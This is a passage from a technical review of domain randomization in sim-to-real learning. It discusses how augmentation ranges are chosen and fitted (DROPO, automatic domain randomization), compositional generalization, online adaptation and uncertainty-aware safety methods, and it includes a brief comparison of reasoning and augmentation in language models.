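Random sampling and worst-case search both require an augmentation range chosen in advance. Wehenkel and colleagues explain why choosing it is hard. If the range leaves out some test conditions, their method loses its guarantee for those conditions. If the range is too broad, the encoder uses part of its limited capacity on systems that never occur, and may become less accurate on the original data than it was before augmentation. Supporters of fitting the range argue that it should come from measurements wherever possible.

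### What narrow and wide ranges cost

Suppose a simulator has 20 uncertain parameters, and an engineer gives each one a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 ranges contain the true values is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. People also tend to be overconfident about their ranges. If each range has only an 80% chance of containing the true value, the joint probability is about 1%. A true value just outside its range may do little harm, especially if the parameter has little influence, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

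Suppose there are ten parameters, and each range is twice as wide as it needs to be. With independent uniform draws, a sample falls in the relevant half of all ten ranges with probability $2^{-10}$, so only about one in a thousand synthetic examples comes from the conditions that matter.

Avoiding the first problem makes the second one worse. To raise the joint probability for 20 parameters from 36% to 95%, each range needs a 99.7% chance of containing the true value. If the engineer's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, each range must be about 54% wider, which multiplies the volume of the 20-parameter region by more than 5,000.

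Irrelevant samples waste computing time, but they reduce accuracy only if the model can't learn the whole range equally well. The three simulated systems described earlier provide little evidence about this, because their augmentation ranges were only slightly wider than the training and test ranges combined.

### Fitting a distribution to recorded data

Researchers usually start by choosing the range from expert judgement and whatever is easy to measure, as with Tobin and colleagues' camera. Several methods automate this step by comparing simulations with recordings of the real system.

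SimOpt, which Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeatedly trains a policy in simulation on the current parameter distribution, runs the policy on the real robot, and moves the distribution towards parameters that reproduce what the robot did. A limit on each move keeps one unusual recording from changing the distribution too much. Each round needs new runs on the real robot, which can be slow or unsafe.

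BayesSim and DROPO can instead use recordings that already exist. As Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, describe them, BayesSim trains a network to predict a distribution over simulator parameters from recorded behaviour, while DROPO searches for the normal distribution that makes the recordings most likely. If each recorded transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$, DROPO's rule is

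$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\phi}\big[P_z(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $P_z$ is the simulator with parameters $z$, and $\phi$ contains the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the distribution $p_\phi$. To test a candidate $\phi$, the algorithm draws several parameter values, simulates the recorded action from the recorded state, and checks how well the predictions match the next state. A search algorithm such as CMA-ES then proposes better candidates.

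A joint distribution can exclude combinations that separate ranges would allow. Suppose a robot slowly pushes a box across a floor. The force it needs depends on the product of the box's mass and the friction coefficient, so the recordings may determine the product to within 5% while the mass and the coefficient each remain uncertain by a factor of two. If the user draws the two values independently and uniformly, and the true product is near the middle of its range, only about one draw in seven gives a product that fits the data. A distribution with the right correlation would mostly avoid draws that don't fit, though the mass and the coefficient would each remain uncertain.

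The width of the fitted distribution is easy to misread. Take a single parameter $\xi^*$ that each recording measures with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a simulator that assumes a noise variance of $\tau^2$. The maximum-likelihood fit has a mean equal to the average measurement and a variance of

$$\hat s^2 = \max(0,\ v - \tau^2),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the measurements. With plenty of data, $v$ approaches $\sigma^2$. If the simulator has the right noise level, the fitted distribution therefore shrinks to a point. If it assumes too little noise, the fit remains wide, even though the parameter itself never varies. The fitted width thus describes variation that the simulator can't otherwise explain, and says nothing about how much the parameter might change next year.

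### What the 2025 guarantees cover

Fickinger and colleagues proved when this kind of fit finds the true parameters. Their paper later appeared as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. They assume that the simulator with some parameter value $\xi^*$ matches the real system exactly, and that the recorded transitions are independent draws from that system. They also need four technical conditions:

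- The simulator's transition probabilities have bounded densities that change continuously with the parameters.
- The search covers a bounded region of means and covariances.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum likelihood under every candidate distribution. (A weaker version of this condition is enough.)
- Only a distribution concentrated entirely at $\xi^*$ reproduces the real dynamics in every state and for every action.

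Under these conditions, the fitted mean converges in probability to $\xi^*$ and the covariance converges to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as $\phi$ changes, the convergence happens almost surely (with probability one). Fickinger and colleagues argue that this extra condition is reasonable even for robots that make hard contact with objects, because a small change in mass or friction usually changes the transition probabilities only slightly.

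The independence assumption is less realistic, since consecutive moments in a robot recording are closely related. A thousand frames of one smooth movement may contain far less information than a thousand separate experiments. The last condition can also fail. If a robot never slips in the recordings, many friction values may explain them equally well. In that case, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of best-fitting distributions, and the data aren't enough to single one out.

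The theoretical gain over uniform ranges follows from the argument of Chen and colleagues, with each simulator's gap $g_m$ now weighted by the probability $w_m$ that the fitted distribution gives it. With $\hat\pi$ and $C$ as before, the policy $\pi_{\text{ODR}}$ with the best weighted average satisfies

$$w_{\text{real}}\, g_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{ODR}}) \le \sum_m w_m g_m(\pi_{\text{ODR}}) \le \sum_m w_m g_m(\hat\pi) \le C,$$

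so its real gap is at most $C/w_{\text{real}}$. Uniform sampling over $M$ simulators has $w_{\text{real}}=1/M$, which gives the earlier bound, $MC$. If the fit puts at least half its probability on the right simulator, the bound falls to $2C$.

Fickinger and colleagues report the following orders of growth for large $M$ and $H$, where $H$ is the number of steps:

| Finite set of simulators | Uniform distribution | Fitted distribution |
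| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly different from one another | $M^3\log(MH)$ | $M^2\log(MH)$ |
| Possibly very similar | $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ | $\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$ |

In the earlier example with 1,000 simulators, the uniform bound became meaningful only after more than 1,100 years of continuous operation. Putting half the probability on the right simulator, with the other constants unchanged, reduces that time to about 25 hours. The bound still can't explain success in an episode of a few seconds.

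A simpler calculation is more informative when the data identify reality almost completely. The best policy for the real simulator has a gap of zero there and at most $H$ elsewhere. Comparing it with the trained policy gives

$$g_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{ODR}}) \le \frac{1-w_{\text{real}}}{w_{\text{real}}}H.$$

If $w_{\text{real}}$ is 99%, the policy loses at most about 1% of the maximum possible reward, however many other simulators there are. But this limiting case is ordinary system identification, with hardly any randomization left. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data users need for their own robot.

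Errors in the simulator weaken the guarantee considerably. For a real system outside the simulator family, Fickinger and colleagues add a penalty of $4H^2\Delta$ to the gap, although their proof gives the smaller value $2H^2\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference in transition probabilities between the fitted model and reality, measured as a total variation distance from 0 to 1. For a policy that runs for 200 steps, the result is useful only if $\Delta$ is below 0.25%. Above that, even the smaller penalty exceeds the largest possible gap.

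### Keeping the fitted range from collapsing

With limited data, the fitted covariance can shrink while the mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore proposed E-DROPO, which adds $\beta H(p_\phi)$ to the log-likelihood. The entropy $H(p_\phi)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the entropy term.

One comparison of DROPO and E-DROPO used a simulated robot that lifts an object, with four unknown masses. With 20 recorded trajectories, the distance between the fitted and true masses was 6.19 kilograms for DROPO and 1.44 kilograms for E-DROPO. With 40 trajectories, the distances were 3.35 and 2.28 kilograms. The errors come mostly from the heaviest body, which weighs 167 kilograms.

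The experiment provides weaker support than these figures suggest. Each search range ran from 20% below the true mass to 20% above it, so guessing the midpoint would have been exactly right. E-DROPO's error also increased when it received twice as much data. The fits had broadly similar spreads, and with $\beta=0.002$ their difference in entropy changed the printed objective, a sum of log-likelihoods over the whole dataset, by less than 0.002. Random variation in the search may account for much of the difference in error. The reported results compare parameter estimates, not how well policies trained on the two distributions work on a robot.

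### Widening the range as performance allows

Other methods start with a narrow range and use the model's own performance to widen it. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, from its 2019 work on solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, maintains a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. It regularly fixes one parameter at a bound, draws the others from their current ranges, and measures performance. For an upper bound $h_i$, the rule is

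$$h_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} h_i+\delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_{\text{high}},\\ h_i-\delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_{\text{low}},\\ h_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average performance over recent trials at that bound, $\delta$ is the step size, and $t_{\text{high}}$ and $t_{\text{low}}$ are thresholds. Lower bounds move the opposite way. The OpenAI team reported better transfer to the real hand than with ranges they had tuned manually.

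Gabriele Tiboni and colleagues turned the same idea into an optimization problem in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023). They look for the distribution with the highest entropy on which the policy still succeeds at least a chosen fraction of the time, and limit how much the distribution can change in each update. With independent uniform ranges, the entropy is the sum of the logarithms of their widths, so doubling the range of an irrelevant parameter adds as much entropy as doubling the range of an important one. The algorithm may widen the irrelevant range first because doing so doesn't hurt performance.

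Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler curriculum for a robot arm that works from camera images. They wait until the policy reaches a chosen success rate and then widen all the visual ranges together. The intended rule appears to be

$$R_c = R_d\lambda^{T} + R_r(1-\lambda^{T}),$$

where $R_d$ is the default setting, $R_r$ is the full random range, $T$ counts episodes and $\lambda$ is a decay coefficient. (Their printed equation omits the exponent on the first $\lambda$, which is probably a mistake because training would then not start from the default.) If $\lambda$ were 0.99, the range would reach 63% of its full width after 100 episodes and 95% after 300. It grows fastest immediately after the trigger, when the policy has the least experience with variation, and it continues to grow even if performance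 drops. OpenAI's rule is safer in this respect because it can narrow the range again.

The resulting policies completed 83 of 90 real trials at assembling connectors, lifting a cube and placing it in a box. Half of the trials added unfamiliar backgrounds, distracting objects or dim light. But policies trained with the same settings and no depth camera completed only 4 of 90, so the curriculum was not enough by itself. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the curriculum with a fixed range, so its contribution is unknown. Xu and Tran's cart-pole experiment is more direct evidence that a curriculum can help training, because one policy never learned to swing the pole upright when the range wasn't widened gradually.

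Unlike DROPO, which uses evidence about the world, all of these rules set the range using evidence about the model. They address the capacity problem by keeping the range from growing faster than the policy can learn. But they can't show whether a parameter value will ever occur, and they may stop widening the range before it includes one that does.

### Deciding which parameters to vary

Even a perfect range helps little if the wrong parameter is varied. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Irena Gao, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues argued that users should vary only the features that differ between domains (sources of data, such as one hospital or one wildlife camera) but don't help predict the answer.

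Wildlife photographs show why the choice is difficult. A classifier should not rely on the particular tree in front of a camera, because other cameras won't have that tree. But habitat, which also differs between cameras, can help distinguish species in a new location, and randomizing the whole background removes that clue. Gao and colleagues therefore cut animals out of photographs and pasted them only onto backgrounds from places where the same species had appeared. This varied the background while preserving some information about habitat.

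For microscope images of tissue, Gao and colleagues varied the stain colour, which differs between hospitals. Accuracy on images from a new hospital rose from 75.3% with the best earlier method to 90.5%. On the wildlife photographs, the macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, rose from 33.3% to 36.5%. The gain on a third dataset of bird recordings was between these two. They also proved for a simple linear model that targeted augmentation can generalize from fewer domains, while randomizing everything that differs between domains can perform poorly.

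These results support using knowledge about the task to choose parameters, which requires someone to have that knowledge. In the tissue images, where the gain was large, the stain was a nuisance unusually easy to distinguish from the object to classify. It is less clear how much of a forest background is a nuisance, and physical parameters such as friction often don't divide this way.

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice about training terrain in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*. They started with a system that trained on symmetrical terrain and followed random speed and turning commands. They found that the robot learned more skills than it needed to ride down a trail, but got too little practice at the skills needed for racing. This is a practical example of the capacity problem, because much of the broad variety in training was irrelevant.

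They replaced the terrain with 1,000 randomly generated sections of trail, each with a clear direction and features such as roots, rocks, drops and curves. The robot later rode all sections of a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail, at an average of 3.26 metres per second. In simulation, it failed up to ten times less often than systems built on the earlier policy. The new system also combined navigation and control in one policy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the terrain alone.

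For a parkour course with a ramp, a gap and stairs, Jenelten and colleagues went further and trained on digital copies of the actual obstacles. Such a narrow distribution makes sense when the task is to master one known course. They noted that the exact geometry and the path they painted on it by hand strongly influenced the robot's behavior, so the result also depends heavily on the designer's choices.

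### When augmentation becomes too strong

Xu and colleagues tested augmentation strength in a robot-arm study. Their vision network learned both to act and to produce similar outputs for complete and partly masked versions of the same image. They varied how much they masked and measured success at lifting a cube in unfamiliar simulated scenes.

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Without this extra objective | 24.6% |
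| Extra objective, no masking | 34.2% |
| 10% masked | 39.8% |
| 40% masked | 19.8% |
| 70% masked | 15.8% |

A little masking helped, but at 40% the policy did worse than without the extra objective, probably because heavy masking often removed the cube or the gripper and the network learned to ignore details it needed. The test covers one task and a short training run, and a mask isn't a physical parameter, but the result is direct evidence that heavy augmentation can be worse than none.

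How much variation is too much also depends on the model. *RandAugment* (Cubuk et al., 2019) found that the best strength for image augmentations such as rotation and colour changes tended to increase with the size of the network and of the training set. This is consistent with the concern about capacity, since a larger network can learn more variation before its accuracy on ordinary images suffers. Copying a range from a larger model may therefore make a small model worse.

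One response is to reject extreme samples before training. The filter should test whether a sample is plausible, for example by checking whether the simulator still reproduces known measurements, rather than rely on the current model's errors alone. A simulated floor with negative friction is impossible and should be rejected, but a pendulum at 0.5 radians per second is only difficult for a model trained on faster ones. Rejecting every example with a large error would remove the data that expert augmentation is supposed to add.

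### Can evidence cover conditions nobody has seen?

Fitting the range requires data from the target conditions, but in robotics that data often exists even when the conditions are new to the policy. A laboratory may have hours of recordings of the real arm under an older controller, and DROPO can use them to fit the simulator before the new policy controls the arm.

Past conditions can also provide evidence about a new one if the user treats them as a sample. Suppose an engineer has measured friction on $n$ floors, and the next floor comes from the same population. The chance that its friction lies outside the range of the first $n$ is

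$$\frac{2}{n+1},$$

because the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and falls outside only if it is the lowest or the highest. With 19 earlier floors the chance is 10%, and with 39 it is 5%. For 20 independent parameters, reaching a 95% chance that all of them stay inside would take about 780 earlier systems. Few robotics groups have measured that many, which is why expert judgement remains necessary even when there is data.

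Neither answer helps if the new condition comes from a different population. Fitting a distribution to the original pendulums would have given frequencies from about 1.5 to 3.1. Collecting more of those pendulums would have located these limits more precisely, but the slow test pendulums would still have been missing. Wehenkel and colleagues could include them only because they already knew the test range.

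Fitting is therefore best supported for a fixed machine with existing recordings, where the main uncertainty is the current values of its parameters. If the machine will wear out or move to a different kind of floor, the user has to add a margin for that change and can't work out its size from the old recordings. It seems sensible to fit the parameters that will stay the same and keep wider ranges for the few that are likely to change. With 20 parameters, doubling the width of three ranges multiplies the volume by 8, while doubling all of them multiplies it by about a million.

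## The case for structure and adaptation instead of wider coverage

Recordings can't include a condition that nobody has recorded, and adding a safety margin to every parameter quickly becomes impractical. Researchers who take the fourth view conclude that no practical range will include everything a model encounters in use. Some of them look for structure that lets a model handle new combinations of familiar values. Others let the model adjust to current conditions, or make it act cautiously when conditions look unfamiliar. Each approach replaces some coverage with an assumption and fails when that assumption is wrong.

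### When effects add

Suppose that two latent parameters have separate effects on an outcome:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = g(z_1) + h(z_2).$$

Pick a reference setting $(a, b)$. For any other setting,

$$f(z_1,z_2) = f(z_1,b) + f(a,z_2) - f(a,b).$$

Everything on the right comes from simulations in which at most one parameter differs from the reference. With two parameters and ten values for each, the user needs 19 simulations (the two sets of ten share the reference) instead of the 100 in a full grid. Each further parameter adds nine simulations, whereas it would make the full grid ten times as large.

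Effects often don't add in the quantity one measures. In the earlier example of friction and gravity, each fell to 0.5 in training, but never together. An object sliding at speed $v$ stops after a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. If the distance is 1 metre when both are 1, the four combinations give:

| Friction | Gravity | Distance (metres) | Base-2 logarithm of distance |
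| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the effects in metres gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 metres for the last row, which is 1 metre too low. Adding them in logarithms gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, or 4 metres, which is correct. A model can therefore handle the new combination if it works in a representation where the effects add.

Sometimes no such representation exists. If two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together, a patient has the same outcome after taking neither drug or only one. Adding the drugs' separate effects then predicts that the combination is harmless too, however the outcome is transformed.

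### The additive latent shift theorem

For sliding objects, a physicist can supply the logarithm. For cells or photographs, a network has to learn the representation from data, and von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, worked out when this is possible. Their motivating problem is to predict how cells respond when an experimenter alters several genes at once, given data on other alterations. They assume that

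$$z^{\text{pert}} = z^{\text{base}} + Wa, \qquad x = f(z^{\text{pert}}).$$

The vector $a$ records what the experimenter did, so $(1,1,0)$ means that the first two of three genes were altered. Each column of $W$ is the shift that one alteration causes in a hidden state $z$, and $f$ turns that state into measurements. Unlike the pendulum's frequency, $a$ is known, but $W$ and $f$ are not.

Their main theorem has four assumptions:

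- The function $f$ has no random component, and both it and its inverse are smooth.
- The unperturbed state has a Gaussian distribution.
- The user knows the number of hidden dimensions, $d$.
- The shifts seen in training, relative to a reference condition $a_0$, span all $d$ dimensions. This takes at least $d$ conditions besides the reference.

A model that satisfies these assumptions and reproduces the measurements under every training condition has found the true hidden space, except for a possible rotation or reflection. That ambiguity has no effect on predictions. The model also gives the correct distribution for any new perturbation that satisfies

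$$a_{\text{test}} - a_0 \in \operatorname{span}\{a_1-a_0, \dots, a_M-a_0\}.$$

Data on untreated cells and on cells with each gene altered alone can therefore determine the effect of every combination. A gene that was never altered in training lies outside the span of the training conditions, so predicting its effect requires extra information that relates it to the other genes.

A simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that correct additivity may not be enough for accurate prediction. Three perturbations shifted a two-dimensional state by $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Perturbations 1 and 2 together gave a shift of $(1,1)$, the same as perturbation 3 alone, and the model predicted the result accurately. Perturbations 1 and 3 together gave $(2,1)$. The model placed the hidden states correctly, but its learned version of $f$ had been trained on hardly any such states, and the predicted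 measurements didn't fully match the true ones.

This happens because the density ratio is large. If the four training datasets are the same size, a state at the centre of the new cloud is about 12,000 times as likely in the test data as in the training data. The theorem still holds because a Gaussian gives every state some probability, so unlimited data would eventually cover them all. Additivity therefore removes the need to try every combination of perturbations, but learning $f$ still requires examples of the states those combinations produce.

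On real cells, the benefit of learning a representation is less clear. The larger of two datasets had 236 perturbations, of which 131 altered two genes. Training included all the single perturbations and a quarter of the doubles. The new method predicted unseen doubles better than earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as a linear regression that adds shifts directly in the measurements. This is stronger evidence for additivity than for the learned representation. Including interactions between genes without losing the guarantee is still an open problem.

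*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) had earlier made the image generator additive, which lets the generator produce reasonable images of unseen combinations.

### Do networks learn to combine factors?

Nothing in the design of an ordinary network makes it treat factors such as shape and colour separately. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the shape of objects in rendered scenes, and withheld some combinations of shape and colour from training. With eight colours in training, accuracy was 99% lower on the withheld combinations than on familiar ones. That is far worse than guessing among the three shapes, so the network had probably learned to infer shape from colour.

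More images of the same kind didn't help, but increasing the number of colours from 8 to 216 raised accuracy on the withheld combinations by as much as 89 percentage points. Even with a quarter of the images, the network trained on 216 colours beat the eight-colour network by a wide margin. Randomly changing the hue of whole images, which is augmentation over a latent parameter, raised accuracy by up to 15 points.

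In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found in controlled experiments that generalization to new combinations of concepts depended on the diversity of the training data rather than its amount. They also proved that a network can generalize perfectly from a few combinations if its representation is a sum of one component per concept. The widely used pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that their representations have only part of this structure.

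Earlier robotics work provides some evidence for exploiting structure. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024), a real robot trained on data from a strategy designed to exploit composition succeeded in 77.5% of trials in new environments with unseen combinations of factors. Policies whose data ignored environmental variation succeeded in 2.5%. This comparison shows that variation matters, but not how close the strategy comes to the performance of covering every combination, which would take more data collection.

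Given these results, it is risky to assume that a network will combine two factors just because it was trained on each of them. A user can easily test this by withholding some combinations from the synthetic training data and evaluating the network on them.

### When the change doesn't affect the answer

Additivity helps with new combinations. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, by Lingjing Kong and colleagues, deals with single values outside the training range. It divides the hidden causes of an image into $c$, which determines the correct label, and $s$, which doesn't:

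$$x = g(c, s), \qquad y = g_y(c).$$

The test image has a familiar $c$, such as "cat", but an $s$ outside the training range, such as a new camera angle. If the model can recover $c$, it can use the classifier it already has. Kong and colleagues prove that recovering $c$ is possible, even with a single test image, under two sets of conditions.

If $s$ may affect every pixel, as camera angle does, it must not move too far. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between images of the true class and of any other class at the edge of the training range, and let $J$ be the fastest rate at which an image can change. The theorem requires $c$ to take finitely many values and

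$$\operatorname{dist}(s, S_{\text{train}}) \le \frac{D}{2J}.$$

Within this limit the image moves by at most $D/2$, which is no more than halfway to another class. If $D$ is 20 and each degree of rotation changes the image by at most 0.5, the guarantee extends 20 degrees beyond the training range. Nobody knows $D$ or $J$ for a set of photographs, so the formula is more useful for explaining the limit than for predicting it.

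If $s$ affects only some of the pixels, as a background does, it can change by any amount, provided that the unaffected pixels are enough to identify $c$ and depend on one another closely enough for the model to group them together. Even a small change can break the first condition. For example, removing the top stroke of a 7 leaves a 1, and no method can recover the original digit from the remaining pixels.

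Kong and colleagues tested the contrast by adding noise to small photographs and using an existing method to adapt the classifier. Errors rose steeply with the strength of the noise when it covered a large area, but hardly changed when it covered a small one. In a synthetic test with two classes, their own method was right 69 to 78% of the time when $s$ affected everything, compared with 45 to 59% for a model trained only on the original data. Accuracy did not fall steadily with distance, although one might expect it to from the theorem. However, each figure came from only 50 test samples and could easily be off by several points.

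The argument assumes that $s$ has no effect on the correct answer, so it doesn't apply to friction, and neither does the invariance method of Robey and colleagues.

### Estimating the parameters in use

For quantities like friction, the model can estimate the current value and act on it. Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik introduced a well-known example for legged robots in 2021, rapid motor adaptation. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) describes it as passing on what a "teacher" encoder knows to a network that sees only the robot's recent history. The method has three steps:

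1. In simulation, where the parameters $z$ are known, the teacher compresses them into a short code $k = \mu(z)$. A policy trains with this code as an extra input.
2. A second network, $\phi$, learns to estimate the same code from the recent history of states and actions $h$, for example by minimizing $\|\phi(h) - \mu(z)\|^2$.
3. The real robot runs only $\phi$ and the policy. When it picks up a load, its movements change, the estimated code changes with them, and the policy adjusts without any further training.

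The code doesn't have to identify every parameter. If only the product of mass and friction affects the motion, the code can represent just that product.

Adaptation replaces wider coverage with the assumption that recent history shows which conditions the robot is in. This assumption can fail if conditions change faster than the history can reveal them. For example, a robot that steps onto ice has to slip a little before $\phi$ can detect the change. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues more broadly that such encoders perform poorly under severe disturbances and react to changes instead of anticipating them. That paper proposes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

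The estimate also depends on the training range. The network $\phi$ serves the same function as the pendulum encoder of Wehenkel and colleagues, and it can fail outside that range for the same reason. Adaptation lets the policy avoid a single compromise for the whole range, but it doesn't by itself extend that range.

Newer systems make the history more informative or train on more variety. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* also trains its history network to predict the robot's dynamics, then adds an adapter to a policy that can already follow movements. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a long history to adapt a single policy to various legged and wheeled robots in the real world. *DexFormer* (2026) controls robot hands without a separate estimation network, but it trains on a wide distribution of randomized hand shapes, so it relies on broad coverage as well as adaptation. *Rapid Embodiment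 Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) adapts online to changes in joint range and trunk mass, but was tested on only one robot platform.

### Updating the weights on test images

An image classifier can also adapt by changing its weights during use. An existing method, MAE-TTT, hides parts of an unlabelled test image and trains the encoder to help reconstruct them. Kong and colleagues added a step that makes the classifier more confident in its prediction, on the theory that this pulls the image towards a familiar value of $c$.

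The paper tests both versions on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, and gives average accuracies of 45.9% without the extra step and 47.8% with it. However, the 15 printed results without the step average 43.3%, so the gain appears to be about 4.5 points rather than 2.

The extra step reduced accuracy by about 10 points for both motion blur and zoom blur, possibly because it rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. If the first prediction is wrong, training on it can make the classifier more confident in the mistake.

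### Noticing unfamiliar dynamics

A fall could destroy a robot before it can learn from the mistake, so some methods try to detect unfamiliar conditions before a policy runs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* does this with an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate how much reward a policy will collect from a given state. Ordinary training makes the critics accurate on data from the current parameter range. An extra term pushes them away from their usual targets on data from a slightly wider range, so that they disagree there.

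The method then computes the critics' variance on recordings from the real robot. If the variance is above a threshold, the user doesn't run the policy. Instead, the method widens the simulator range, continues training, and repeats the test.

On ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, the researchers recorded ten runs with a safe existing policy. A new policy trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body failed the variance test. The policy passed after they widened the range to 3 kilograms either way, so they didn't need the simulator's default of 5 kilograms. The robot then carried a 3-kilogram load over three surfaces for 60 seconds at a time and completed every run.

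These runs show that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. A test in simulation provides better evidence on that point. The researchers changed the mass of a four-legged robot and ran policies whether or not they passed the variance test. Higher variance went with much lower reward.

The paper assumes that critics disagree whenever the dynamics are unfamiliar, and it offers a proof that the correct reward estimates must differ whenever the real parameters lie outside the training range. But the proof's stated assumptions only limit how fast rewards and transitions can vary between states and actions. They allow a parameter that has no effect on the robot, in which case the estimates don't differ. Even when the correct estimates do differ, separately trained critics could have the same error and agree.

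The printed threshold also looks wrong. It is the 5th percentile of the variance in familiar runs, which would flag 95% of them as unfamiliar, so the researchers probably meant the 95th. More fundamentally, the method needs recordings from the target conditions, as the fitting methods do, and it has so far varied only one parameter at a time.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, build caution into training instead. They separate a robot's reward from its safety cost, such as the number of collisions, and require the expected cost to stay within a budget. Ordinary domain randomization can satisfy this in simulation and violate it in reality. Their bound on the real cost of a policy $\pi$ shows why:

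$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_z[C_z(\pi)] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D(s,a)].$$

Here $C_z$ is the cost in a simulator with parameters $z$, and $D(s,a)$ is the distance between simulated and real predictions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The constant $L$ measures how sharply future costs depend on the state, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, determines how much future costs count. A policy can therefore look safe in simulation and still exceed the budget if it often visits states where the simulators predict badly.

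Nobody can compute $D$ without real data. The method instead asks $n$ simulators with different parameters to predict the next state, and adds their disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s'_{1j},\dots,s'_{nj}),$$

where $s'_{ij}$ is component $j$ of simulator $i$'s prediction. If a fast turn leads to very different positions depending on friction, it becomes expensive, and the policy learns to slow down. The theorem guarantees that the real cost stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch, and if some policy can meet the stricter budget at all. It limits the expected cost, so an individual run can still go over.

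In tests on a small race car and a Unitree Go1 robot dog, the new method stayed within the budget, while ordinary domain randomization greatly exceeded it. The car also earned more reward with the new method, because the ordinary policy tended to overshoot its target. The robot dog completed all ten trials without falling. A competing robust method, with its default settings, followed commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy safe and added little training time.

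The results are strong, though the hardware evaluation had only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the dog. The method also assumes that the simulators' predictions differ where they are wrong. If all the simulators leave out a loose joint, they can make the same wrong prediction. The variance is then zero, and no value of $\lambda$ produces a penalty. As and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation requires a limited mismatch and works best when the real system is close to the simulated ones. The randomized parameters therefore still have to include something that makes the predictions differ in the dangerous states.

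### Reasoning instead of augmentation in language models

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) compares augmentation during training with extra computation at test time in language models. It uses "latent" for facts that follow from a model's stored knowledge but aren't stated in its training data, not for parameters of a generator, so it is only loosely related to domain randomization.

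Researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. For example, if every A is a B and every B has some property, the model should conclude that every A has that property. In the augmentation approach, a language model read all the facts and wrote implications, which the researchers added to the training data. In the reasoning approach, they used reinforcement learning to train Gemini to recall relevant facts and work through them before answering.

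They also taught the model a second collection of facts, with new names and partly different properties, but used no augmentation or reinforcement learning on it. On this second collection, the model trained with augmentation did no better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, even though both had received reinforcement learning on the first collection. The reasoning model did about as well as it had on the first collection.

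This is good evidence that reasoning carries over to new facts and augmentation doesn't. It doesn't show that augmenting the second collection too would have failed, and a user could do that with extra work. The two collections also had the same depth and branching, so the test provides little evidence about facts with a very different structure.

Reasoning depends on the model recalling the facts it needs and connecting them. It worked much less well for pure reversals, in which a model learns a description of a named person and must then name the person from the description. In a successful attempt, the reasoning model listed names it remembered and checked the description of each, which works only if it recalls the right name and checks it accurately. Reasoning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but both were well behind a model that had all the facts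 in its prompt.

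## How the number of samples grows with the number of parameters

Wehenkel and colleagues describe their physical parameters as "covered densely via sampling", and suspect that a problem with many more parameters would need worst-case search instead. Whether they are right depends on what the samples are for. Covering a parameter space densely quickly becomes impossible as parameters are added, but measuring average performance over that space takes no more samples with a hundred parameters than with one.

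### Counting cells

The pendulum's augmentation range, 0.5 to 3.5 radians per second, can be divided into 30 cells, each 0.1 wide. If the user draws 2,000 frequencies at random, each cell gets about 67. The table shows what happens when the same 2,000 draws cover more parameters, each with 30 cells.

| Parameters | Cells | Samples per cell | Empty cells | Random draws needed to reach every cell |
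| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 67 | almost none | 120 |
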